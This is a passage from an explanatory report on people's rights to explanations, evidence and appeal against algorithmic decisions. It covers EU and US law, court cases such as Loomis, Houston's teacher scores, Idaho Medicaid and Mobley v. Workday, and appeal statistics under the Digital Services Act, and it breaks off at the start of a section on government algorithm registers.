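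The delay weakens Article 86 in other ways. Deployers don't yet have to tell people they used a high-risk system, so some people won't know they have anything to ask about. A bank that bought its system may not have received the instructions that would help it answer. Complaints also need a regulator to receive them, and several member states had still not appointed all their authorities by the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

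### Platform workers

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 gives more practical rights to people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. It covers decisions that an automated system takes or supports, so a platform can't avoid it by having an employee approve the result. Workers can ask for an explanation and discuss the facts and reasons with a contact person who has the authority and training to explain them. If the platform suspends a worker's account or refuses to pay, it must give written reasons. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account.

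A worker or their representative can then request a review, and the platform must send a precise and reasoned written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it promptly or, if that is impossible, pay adequate compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, which can include changing the system or no longer using it. The directive therefore provides reasons, a forum and a remedy. But the duty to correct applies only if the decision infringed the worker's rights, and a platform may dispute whether an ordinary mistake about a late delivery does so.

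EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A directive binds governments, so couriers generally can't enforce it against a private platform until their country has passed a law implementing it. Couriers in a country that missed the deadline have to rely on the GDPR in the meantime.

### American notices of refusal

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending and requires a lender that refuses credit to send an adverse-action notice within 30 days of a completed application. The lender must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Under the act's implementing regulation, citing internal standards or a failure to reach the qualifying score isn't enough. The bank's reassuring notice, with its "advanced system" that "weighed many factors", would therefore be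 illegal.

The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. But the official commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and a lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. How much a reason helps depends on what the applicant already knows. A woman who has always paid on time would notice a mistake if she read "delinquent past credit obligations", but she might not realize from "length of residence" that the lender has her old address.

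The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives her a way to check. If the lender relied on a credit report, its notice must include the name of the agency that supplied the report, any credit score the lender used, and the key factors that lowered that score. She then has 60 days to request a free copy of her file, and can dispute anything inaccurate. The agency must normally investigate within 30 days and correct or delete whatever it can't verify.

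Together the two laws could let the applicant trace the refusal to the two missed payments and get them removed from her file. Neither law requires the lender to reopen her application, so she has to apply again, and by then the house she wanted may have been sold. The notice doesn't have to include the lender's cut-off, so she can't tell beforehand whether the correction will be enough for approval.

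The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that wrote the regulation, addressed AI in circulars in 2022 and 2023. It said that a lender must give specific reasons even if its algorithm is too complex to understand. It also warned lenders against ticking the closest item on a sample list of reasons when the true reason was something else, such as a customer's shopping habits. These circulars interpret the law and don't create duties of their own. The bureau could withdraw them without changing what the act and its regulation require, so applicants can rely more safely on the regulation.

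### Colorado's attempt at a general law

American credit notices don't help people whom an algorithm turns down for a school place or an operation. Colorado's AI Act, signed in May 2024, was the first broad state law to cover such decisions. It applied to AI systems that played a substantial part in decisions about education, employment, lending, health care, housing, insurance, and government or legal services. After an unfavourable decision, the organisation that made it had to disclose its reasons, how far AI had contributed, and the type and source of the data. The person could correct wrong data and appeal. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the act, so a person whose appeal failed couldn't sue under it.

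The governor had doubts about the act and signed it expecting revisions. In August 2025, lawmakers failed to agree on a substantive compromise and instead delayed the act's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. An early version of the bill that délayed it would have let people request up to 20 personal characteristics that had most influenced a decision. Consumer and labour groups backed the bill, while business associations objected to its rules on liability. The federal government criticised the act in an executive order in December 2025, and in April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to block it on free-speech grounds.

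Because the act has been delayed and revised, the 2024 text is better evidence of what legislators were once willing to grant than of what a Coloradan can demand today. It showed that a legislature could put rights to reasons, data correction and an appeal into one law covering many kinds of decision. It also showed how hard it is to keep those rights in the law, since more than 100 companies and organisations hired lobbyists to shape it.

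### Arguments for telling people less

Companies most often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where it would compromise such a secret. The CJEU held that a country can't decide the matter in advance. A company that claims a secret has to show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much that person may see. Protecting secrets may justify withholding some of the information, but not all of it.

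This stops companies from being the sole judges of their own secrets, and gives the claim a fair hearing when it has substance, as it sometimes does. If a score is a simple weighted sum of ten factors, a competitor could work out the whole formula from the data and scores of eleven suitably different customers. But those customers may already be entitled to their own data and scores, so an explanation would reveal little more. Colorado's act simply exempted trade secrets from disclosure.

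The Austrian expert's list raised a serious privacy objection because it would have shown CK other people's scores, and removing their names might not have hidden who they were. The CJEU again responded by letting a regulator or court see the material first. This protects the other customers and still allows the agency's account to be tested.

Legislators have dealt with gaming partly by exempting particular uses. The AI Act's list of high-risk systems leaves out those that detect financial fraud, and Colorado's act exempted anti-fraud software unless it played a substantial part in an important decision. These exemptions are more precise than cutting back every explanation, but they also affect innocent people. For example, a customer whose bank account is mistakenly frozen for fraud can't use Article 86 of the AI Act to find out why.

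Cost has probably been the most effective argument recently. The European Parliament and Council postponed the rules for high-risk systems partly because late technical standards could have made compliance much more expensive. Colorado exempted some organisations with fewer than 50 full-time staff from certain disclosures. Freiesleben and colleagues concede that training extra models and answering everyone's new evidence could burden lenders, but reply that the right to contest is close to meaningless without such information. They suggest that an organisation that can't afford to support challenges perhaps shouldn't automate the decision.

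That reply is much stronger for the cheap items on their list than for the most expensive ones. A small lender could reasonably object to training 100 models to refuse one loan. But a bank already holds the record it used and can send a copy for very little, and American lenders have had to give refused applicants specific reasons since the 1970s.

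## Court and regulatory cases: when disclosure overturned a decision

Legal rights to data and reasons matter most when an organisation won't admit a mistake. A court can then force it to hand over material it would never have volunteered. In American lawsuits this happens mainly during discovery, when each side must produce documents and answer the other's questions. Court records therefore often show both what an organisation first told people and what it later had to reveal.

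### A survey of 168 disputes

Stewart, who proposed letting people query the models used to judge them, collected 168 disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, some of them handled by regulators. The disputes came from legal databases, lists of enforcement actions, journalism and campaign groups' records. In each one, an algorithm had played a material part in a decision against identifiable people, and they or their representatives had challenged the decision through formal channels.

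Stewart coded how much evidence the challengers got. Full access meant the input data, the outputs, and either the system's logic or comparable cases. Partial access meant outputs or patterns in aggregate data, and no access meant the system stayed opaque throughout. A challenge counted as successful if it led to a favourable judgment, a court order, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

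| Access to evidence | Won | Lost | Unresolved | Success rate in resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Challengers with some access won 101 of 109 resolved cases, or 93%. The only win without access was in California, where the state reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits after a public outcry and pressure from legislators.

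Stewart describes two gates that a challenge must pass. The procedural gate is access to evidence, and the doctrinal gate is a legal rule that recognises the claim. All six challenges that failed despite full access to the evidence were suits against online platforms such as Facebook and Grindr. Stewart attributes these defeats to Section 230, an American law that shields platforms from liability for what users post.

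The survey also compares evidence with explanations. Challengers with access won 94% of the time, whether they had received detailed explanations or none. The four challengers who got detailed explanations but no further evidence all lost. But four cases are very few, and nearly everyone with access won, so there was almost no variation in outcomes that the quality of an explanation could account for.

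### How much of the pattern holds up

Stewart did all the coding alone, then recoded 50 cases two weeks later and classified access the same way in 47 of them. That shows consistency, but Stewart could have made the same mistakes both times. The published list of cases also doesn't match the table. The list has 94 wins in 101 cases with access and 1 win in 14 cases without. Part of the discrepancy comes from disputes with Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn, which the article's text treats as defeats with access but its list records as defeats without access.

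The 48 unresolved cases create more uncertainty. If every pending challenge with access failed and every one without it succeeded, the success rates would be 72% and 64%, respectively. That is unlikely, but the gap in the table could shrink considerably.

Cases that reach court are unusual. Lawyers turn away clients who can't prove anything, and an organisation may settle once discovery turns up something embarrassing. A judge may also be more willing to order disclosure when the case is strong. Stewart accepts all this and doesn't claim that access causes success.

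The coding rules may also help produce the result. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim, such as that a system penalised applicants over 50, and no access if they could say only that it was biased. But people who can make a specific claim probably have a better case anyway. In some disputes, access was also the outcome being sought. CK, the Austrian woman who couldn't get a phone contract, went to court for an explanation and won access that way.

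Other challengers had no evidence partly because no court or regulator fully heard their cases. Of the 13 defeats without access in Stewart's list, three were disputes with Uber or Lyft that ended because of arbitration clauses, and two were complaints on which the Federal Trade Commission took no action.

Judges dismissed all six platform cases before discovery, so the plaintiffs never had the full access that Stewart credits them with. The judges took the alleged facts as true and asked whether the law offered a remedy. In two of the six, *Gonzalez v. Google* and *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the US Supreme Court didn't rest its decision on Section 230. The cases still illustrate the doctrinal gate, but they show that a claim can fail there before it reaches the procedural gate.

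So the success rates are a poor guide to how much a particular person would gain from seeing the evidence. Still, it seems safe to conclude that people rarely win a recorded dispute while the system stays opaque, and that evidence doesn't help when the law doesn't recognise the complaint.

### A prison sentence and a secret score

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to attempting to flee an officer and operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His sentencing report included high-risk scores from COMPAS, the private tool that predicts reoffending. The judge referred to the scores and, according to ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*, sentenced him to six years.

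Loomis could see his scores and check the answers and criminal record behind them, but he couldn't see how COMPAS weighted those inputs because the company that sold it treated the weights as a trade secret. He argued that this violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld his sentence because he could check the inputs and the sentencing judge had other reasons for it. Nobody compelled the company to reveal the weights, so the case exposed no error in his score.

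Stewart codes this as a case without access, but Loomis had both the output and the inputs, which looks more like partial access. Stewart also says the court called the tool's opacity "a significant problem", but the phrase comes from Justice Abrahamson's separate opinion, where it described the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS.

Since the ruling, sentencing reports have had to warn judges that the company keeps its method secret, that no study has validated the tool for Wisconsin, and that some studies question whether it disproportionately rates Black offenders as high-risk. *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*, from Today's General Counsel, adds that judges can't use the score to justify a longer or shorter sentence. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) notes that the court cited ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS. Its reporters had obtained the scores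 of thousands of people in Florida through a public records request to compare them with later arrests, which Loomis could not have done from his own file.

These warnings are addressed to the judge, as the advice user, and give the defendant nothing new to check. A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *State v. Loomis* (2017), argued that they were unlikely to change how judges weigh the scores. Although the ruling listed the tool's weaknesses, the vendor uses it as promotion. equivant's web page *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* presents the ruling under the words "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing".

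### Teachers whose scores nobody could check

In 2011 Houston's school district began rating teachers with EVAAS, software from the company SAS. Roughly speaking, EVAAS compares how much a teacher's students improve on tests with the state average. SAS then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and anyone below −2 got the lowest rating, "well below" expected growth. A teacher at −1.99 was rated only "below", although the difference between −1.99 and −2.01 is not statistically meaningful. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

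The district gave teachers a general description of the method, a guide to reading their reports, and a list of the students whose results counted towards their scores. It repeatedly refused public records requests for the algorithm, saying that SAS's methods were trade secrets. Nine teachers and their union sued in 2014.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), heard in the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, the school district admitted that it never checked the teacher scores it received from SAS, and that teachers who tried to reproduce their own scores would fail. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher would get.

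Some of the most damaging evidence came from the district's own list of frequently asked questions. In it, the district told teachers that correcting one score would mean paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores. The judge reasoned that if one wrong score could alter all the others, a teacher couldn't verify her own score without the data behind everybody's.

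The judge relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests after someone had destroyed the urine samples. That court had held that due process required a chance to retest the samples, and that a description of the laboratory's methods was no substitute. The judge thought the same principle applied to the teachers. He agreed that the teachers couldn't force SAS to reveal its secrets, but said the remedy was to overturn the policy while "leaving the trade secrets intact".

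This ruling only let the due process claim go to trial. The judge threw out the teachers' other claims, including the claim that using the scores was irrational, because the constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". He did not find that any particular teacher's score was wrong. The district settled in October 2017, and the teachers' union AFT announced that the district had agreed to restrict its use of value-added scores and pay $237,000 towards legal costs. Education Week (2017) likewise reported that the due process claim arose because neither teachers nor the district could verify the scores.

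Houston isn't in Stewart's survey, and it doesn't fit the two gates well. The teachers succeeded because they couldn't get the evidence. A public employer may not end someone's contract on grounds she can't check. Loomis made a similar argument and lost, partly because he could check his inputs and his judge had other reasons for the sentence. The Houston district also said that scores were only one factor, but its targets for removing low-scoring teachers made that hard to believe.

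### Idaho's formula for disability care

Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home instead of in institutions. A formula, known as the budget tool, set how much each person could spend. In 2011 the state began making major cuts, and some people lost more than half of their budgets. The notices didn't explain the reductions, and the state treated the formula as a trade secret.

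More than a dozen people sued in 2012, in the case now known as *K.W. v. Armstrong*. Their lawyers obtained what the notices had left out, including the formula, through court orders and discovery. Richard Eppink, the legal director of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho, later said that the state had discarded about two-thirds of the records it planned to use to build the formula, because they contained errors or made no sense.

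In 2014 the court let the suit proceed on behalf of everyone in the programme and halted the cuts, which restored an estimated $16 million, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults*. The court decided the main claims in its *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2016). According to a later order in the case, *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025), the court had found the tool arbitrary and unreliable and the notices inadequate. It had also held that the state must get a suitable representative to commit to helping a participant before reviewing a cut to their budget. The court therefore treated a helper as part of fair procedure, which is consistent with the experience of the housing applicants near Boston and Chennai.

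The parties settled later in 2016. Courthouse News reported that existing budgets would stay in place while the state designed a new tool, which might take two years. Participants would get clearer notices, free training in how to appeal, and a written standard for what they had to show. The National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* reported that they could also copy their whole assessment, including the scoring book the assessor fills in. A participant could then find out, for example, whether the assessor had wrongly recorded that she could cook.

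The state then considered a replacement whose publisher doesn't let Medicaid recipients read the manual. A judge ruled that withholding the manual even during appeals "defies logic", the ACLU of Idaho reported. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the state still has no fair replacement for the formula. The court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the process.

### Drivers dismissed by an app

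Uber and its rival Ola use software to allocate rides, set pay and look for fraud. Uber closed several drivers' accounts after telling them, in general terms, that it had detected fraud or improper use of the app. Drivers in Britain and Portugal used their rights under the GDPR to ask both companies for their data and an explanation of the automated decisions. The companies provided some of this and withheld the rest, citing trade secrets and the need to protect their systems.

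The App Drivers & Couriers Union and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange helped drivers take the companies to court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its international headquarters. In 2021 a district court ordered the release of some data but accepted Uber's claim that staff, not software alone, had decided on the dismissals. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed much of this in April 2023. It found that the human contribution to several dismissals was little more than "a purely symbolic act". It ordered the companies to explain automated decisions about matters such as dismissals, pay and fraud scores, and held that trade secrets didn't justify a blanket refusal.

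The case revealed an error in Uber's description of its own process. If human review is largely a formality, Article 22 of the GDPR applies and the drivers can contest the decision. The appeal didn't establish whether each driver had committed fraud, so they mainly won information they could use to contest it. In October 2023, a Dutch court found that Uber still hadn't fully complied in two drivers' cases and owed €584,000 in penalties.

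Stewart lists this litigation four times, each time as a win with access, which makes one long dispute look like four separate confirmations of the pattern. In all four entries, the drivers were suing largely for the access itself.

### Applicants who don't know whether software scored them

Starting in 2018, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for roughly a hundred jobs at employers that used Workday's recruitment software, and was rejected for all of them. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), some of the rejections in the case came within hours, which made applicants suspect that no human had read their applications. They had little other evidence for this suspicion.

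Mobley complained to the federal employment regulator in June 2021. The regulator dismissed the complaint in November 2022, and he sued in February 2023 (Mealey's, *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, 2025). Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the claim that its tools put protected groups at a disadvantage proceed. In May 2025 she let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 that they could join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so.

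Discovery has produced Workday's customer list, which applicants need in order to find out which employers used the disputed features. But a right to obtain evidence helps people only if they use it. In a January 2026 order, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026), Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California complained that Mobley's lawyers had issued no subpoenas to employers in the three months since they got the list, and had apparently not downloaded whole volumes of documents for several months. According to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026), the lawyers disputed this and said they were in talks about joining the case with the AARP Foundation, the charitable arm of an organisation for older Americans, and others.

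Lin ruled in June that Workday must also face claims under California law, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported. In July she refused to let Workday appeal early against a ruling on age discrimination, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* In September the applicants asked to bring their claims as a class action.

On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up the group of 15,000. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers make the decisions and that there is "no evidence" that its AI scored most of the people who joined. It also says that applicants describe the same rejections and lack of replies from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. The applicants'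 expert couldn't analyse age because the discovery data doesn't include it.

Some of these points are reasonable. If applicants report the same treatment with and without the AI, their reports are weak evidence against the AI. But applicants can't tell from a rejection letter whether software scored them, so the lack of basic disclosure now helps the defence. They would have known years ago if an employer had told each of them "our software scored your application 41 out of 100". Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. The court hasn't yet decided whether the tools discriminate, and no applicant has had a rejection reversed.

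### Who forced the evidence out

The organisation's first explanation did not change the decision in any of the five disputes. Loomis had the fullest explanation of his own result but lost. In Houston and Idaho, lawyers used lawsuits to get formulas, admissions and internal policies, and then won changes to the systems. The Amsterdam drivers had to go to an appeal court to get answers the companies had refused to give them. The Houston list of questions is a partial exception because the district published it voluntarily, but lawyers had to turn it into evidence.

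Overturning these decisions also took organisations. Few teachers could have paid for the expert who tried to reproduce the Houston scores, and a union has reasons to continue a case after one member has left. The ACLU has pursued the Idaho case for more than a decade. Stewart's figures are consistent with this. Government agencies had access to evidence in all 34 of their resolved cases, while challengers with private lawyers or no lawyer had it in 23 of 32. Agencies have legal powers to demand documents, but they can also choose the cases they expect to prove.

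However, lawsuits are a biased test of voluntary explanations. If a bank's letter shows a woman that someone else's missed payments are in her file, and the bank corrects the error that week, no court will hear about it. Case reports leave out the explanations that worked, so they can't show that compulsion is always necessary.

### People who never complained

Court cases also leave out people who had a good case but did nothing. Suppose a system wrongs 1,000 people, of whom 20 get evidence and sue, and 19 win. A survey of court cases would show a 95% success rate, although 981 people got nothing. The rate would be the same if the system had wronged a million people and the same 20 had sued.

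Figures on the scale of recruitment software are hard to find. According to the plaintiffs in the Workday case, people submitted more than 356 million applications through its software in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers, which leaves over 300 million applications without an offer. Many came from the same people, and most rejections were probably fair or had nothing to do with AI. Nobody outside the companies can say how many were unfair and involved AI, and knowing that 15,000 people joined the lawsuit doesn't help much in estimating that number.

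In Houston, the union's president went through district documents and found 12 members whose contracts the district had moved to end because of low scores. All 12 resigned, retired or accepted reassignment without going through termination proceedings. The district also approved severance packages for dozens of other teachers it had proposed to let go over performance and lack of student progress. None of these teachers would have appeared in a count of contested dismissals, and they are in the court record only because other teachers sued.

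## Records of disclosure in use: notices, appeals and company reports

Some laws make organisations disclose information routinely, without anyone having to sue. These records can cover people who would never appear in a court report, including those who had grounds to complain but didn't. They also show whether a disclosure comes with a way to get something changed, and how many people use it.

### Hiring tools in New York City

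Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test them every year for bias by race and sex. Employers must post a summary of the results online and tell candidates that they use such a tool. The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group with the highest rate. If a tool advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. By convention, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.4 can keep using the tool under this law.

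For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University acted as job seekers and searched for the disclosures of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, of which 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers that had openings in New York City at the time.

The figures don't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers could use identical software and only one be covered, because its recruiters give the score a little more weight. An employer with nothing on its website may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may send its notices by email. It may also still be looking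 for an auditor, have never heard of the law, have put the report where nobody can find it, or be hiding a bad result. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. Of the 26 employers that replied when the researchers wrote to them, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The published audits look favorable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, if not most, fall below 0.8. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two areas, and did not reply when the researchers asked about it. Employers have a financial reason to withhold such results. The city can fine them up to $1,500 per violation per day, but a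 discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and the plaintiff could use the report as evidence.

Even a job seeker who finds a report can do little with it. It gives selection rates for groups, so it doesn't show how the tool scored her or whether it misread her CV. She can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it, for example because she has a disability. Her only sure way to avoid the tool is not to apply. The audits also don't cover age discrimination, which is the main complaint of the applicants suing Workday.

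### Two complaints in two years

A job seeker who suspects a breach can complain to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement during the law's first two years. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

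The department had also checked 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems. A technology firm's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that the department received two complaints in those two years.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But two complaints are about what one would expect if most callers never got through, or if most applicants didn't know that a tool had scored them. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to investigate why complaints were so rare, or to set up ways of finding breaches that nobody had complained about. Those recommendations were probably the most important, because an employer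 that fails to post a required notice gives its applicants no sign that there is anything to complain about. Enforcement that relies on complaints will therefore mostly catch employers that have disclosed something.

Enforcement may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes a department with a more aggressive commissioner, more money and staff, and a new data analysis division. The department's priorities include algorithmic decision-making. These changes could lead to many more notices and audits, but they would not get a rejected applicant's application reconsidered, because the law penalizes employers for failing to disclose and does not affect the hiring decision.

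### Reasons for removing a post

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) entitles people to much more information. If a platform such as Facebook or TikTok removes a user's post or suspends their account, it must send them a "clear and specific statement of reasons". *Record Sufficiency* (2026) lists what the statement must contain: the restriction and how long it lasts, the facts the platform relied on, whether it used automated means, the rule it applied and why the content breaks that rule, and how to seek redress.

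This is close to the itemised loan notice. The user also has an advantage over most refused applicants, because she knows what she posted and can usually compare it with the rule herself. She can complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform must review the decision under the supervision of qualified staff. If that fails, she can go to an independent dispute body or to court.

Online platforms also send a copy of each statement, stripped of personal data, to a public database. For *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected 630 million statements that eight social media platforms filed for the second half of 2025. Users can't find their own cases in the database, so this part of the disclosure is for regulators and researchers.

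The data from all eight platforms had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness, even though the EU had just standardised their periodic reports. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million people. Its owner, Google, blamed a lack of precise guidance and the difficulty of recognising one person on several devices. Earlier research that Trujillo and colleagues review found that most statements cited the platform's terms of service without naming the provision, a more serious problem for the people affected. It also found that Facebook, Instagram and X reported heavy use of fully automated moderation in their periodic reports, but did not describe the decisions as fully automated in the database. Researchers could detect this discrepancy only because the law requires platforms to report the same decisions in both places.

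### Millions of appeals

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that by February 2026, users had appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' complaint systems, and platforms had reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million.

The rate seems to have been higher recently. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a personal blog post by Maynard that tallies the platforms' own reports, counts 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome in the second half of 2025. The platforms reversed 39% of these decisions, at least in part. Google Search had another 17.8 million complaints and did not disclose how any of them ended. Including them would put the overall rate between 28%, if Google rejected every complaint, and 56%, if it accepted every one.

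| Service | Complaints, July to December 2025 | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Search | 17.8 million | not disclosed |

At most of these services, then, the promise of review isn't an empty one. Even YouTube reversed itself about 670,000 times in six months.

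In October 2025, the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users explain their objections or provide evidence when appealing a decision. RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026) notes that platforms can be fined up to 6% of their global revenue for breaching the DSA.

Appealing also carries a risk, because platforms may stop handling complaints from people who keep sending obviously unfounded ones. Maynard counts 1.65 million such suspensions in the half-year. YouTube imposed 1.5 million of them, about one for every five complaints it decided. Some of those users were no doubt wasting everybody's time, but YouTube decides which complaints are unfounded, and a suspended user can't use its complaint system to challenge a later decision that is wrong.

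### What a reversal rate leaves out

A platform that reverses 40% of the decisions people appeal has not necessarily got 40% of its decisions wrong. People who appeal are a small and unusual group. Let *e* be the share of all decisions that are wrong, *w* the share of wrong decisions that users appeal, and *c* the share of correct ones that they appeal. If the reviewers always get it right,

reversal rate = *ew* / (*ew* + (1 − *e*)*c*)

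Very different values of *e* can produce the same rate. Here are two invented platforms that each make a million decisions.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Wrong decisions that users appeal | 6,000 (30%) | 6,000 (3%) |
| Correct decisions that users appeal | 9,000 (0.9%) | 9,000 (1.1%) |
| Reversal rate | 40% | 40% |
| Wrong decisions that nobody corrects | 14,000 | 194,000 |

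Platform B makes ten times as many mistakes as Platform A, but their appeal statistics are identical. Platform B's statements may be harder to understand, or its users may have given up on appealing.

Even if all 45.3 million complaints had concerned the eight social media platforms that filed 630 million statements, users would have appealed only about 7% of those decisions. Nobody knows how many of the other 93% were wrong. The error rate among appealed decisions could be higher than the overall rate, because people with a good case have more reason to complain. It could also be lower, if the people with good cases are the ones who don't understand the notice.

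Comparisons between services have the same problem. SHEIN's 93.5% might mean that it removes products carelessly, or that it removes them on the slightest suspicion and expects honest sellers to ask for them back. YouTube's 9.6% might reflect careful moderation, many hopeless complaints or unsympathetic reviewers. To find out, somebody would have to review a random sample of decisions, including ones that nobody appealed. That would give an estimate of *e*, which a regulator could use to work out what share of the mistakes the appeals had corrected.

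### Winning an appeal by default

A user who loses a complaint can take it to an independent dispute body, but very few do. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 1,800 complaints that users lost. Of the 7,770 that ended in a decision, 85.5% went against the platform.

That result is less damaging to the platforms than it looks, given how the disputes end. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, handles disputes about six platforms. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it received more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026, about half of them within its remit, and decided just over 10,000.

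| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Centre reviewed the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
| Centre reviewed the content and disagreed | 1,714 | 17% |
| Platform never supplied the content, so the user won by default | 7,378 | 72% |

When the rulings are counted together, users won 88% of the time, which suggests that default rulings also account for much of the 85.5%. When the centre could see the content, it sided with the user in 59% of cases. The European Commission's figure for several dispute bodies in the first half of 2025 is 52%. These rates have the same problem as the platforms' own, but to a greater degree, because the people who reach this stage have twice had to decide whether to pursue their case.

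A user who wins by default may still get nothing, because the centre's rulings aren't binding. The centre says it still doesn't receive consistent information on whether platforms carry them out. The problem is worst for people who have lost a whole account. More than 5,000 of their requests fell within the centre's remit, but by the end of March 2026 platforms had supplied the content for fewer than 150. In some cases the platform said it couldn't find the content or sent the text of the user's profile instead. The centre reports that it hears every week from frustrated users who won by default but still can't log in.

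The system can work well when a platform cooperates. A Czech photographer submitted a dispute in December 2025 after Facebook removed their picture for nudity. The centre looked at the picture, saw that it was blurred as the rules required, and recommended restoring it for adults. Meta put it back in March 2026.

The centre started with a grant from the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*. RTÉ (2025) reported that the fees platforms pay for each case would fund it, so it benefits from a steady supply of disputes, and reporting that users have a good chance of winning helps to attract them. That doesn't make its figures wrong. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, which uses data from several dispute bodies, Eder, Russo and colleagues also name platforms'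 participation and information-sharing among the main constraints, though some of them work for a dispute body too.

### Registers of government algorithms

A public register describes systems rather than individual decisions. The Dutch government opened its algorithm register in December 2022, after a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. Since 2024, British central government departments have had to use a standard form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, for tools that significantly influence decisions about the public.

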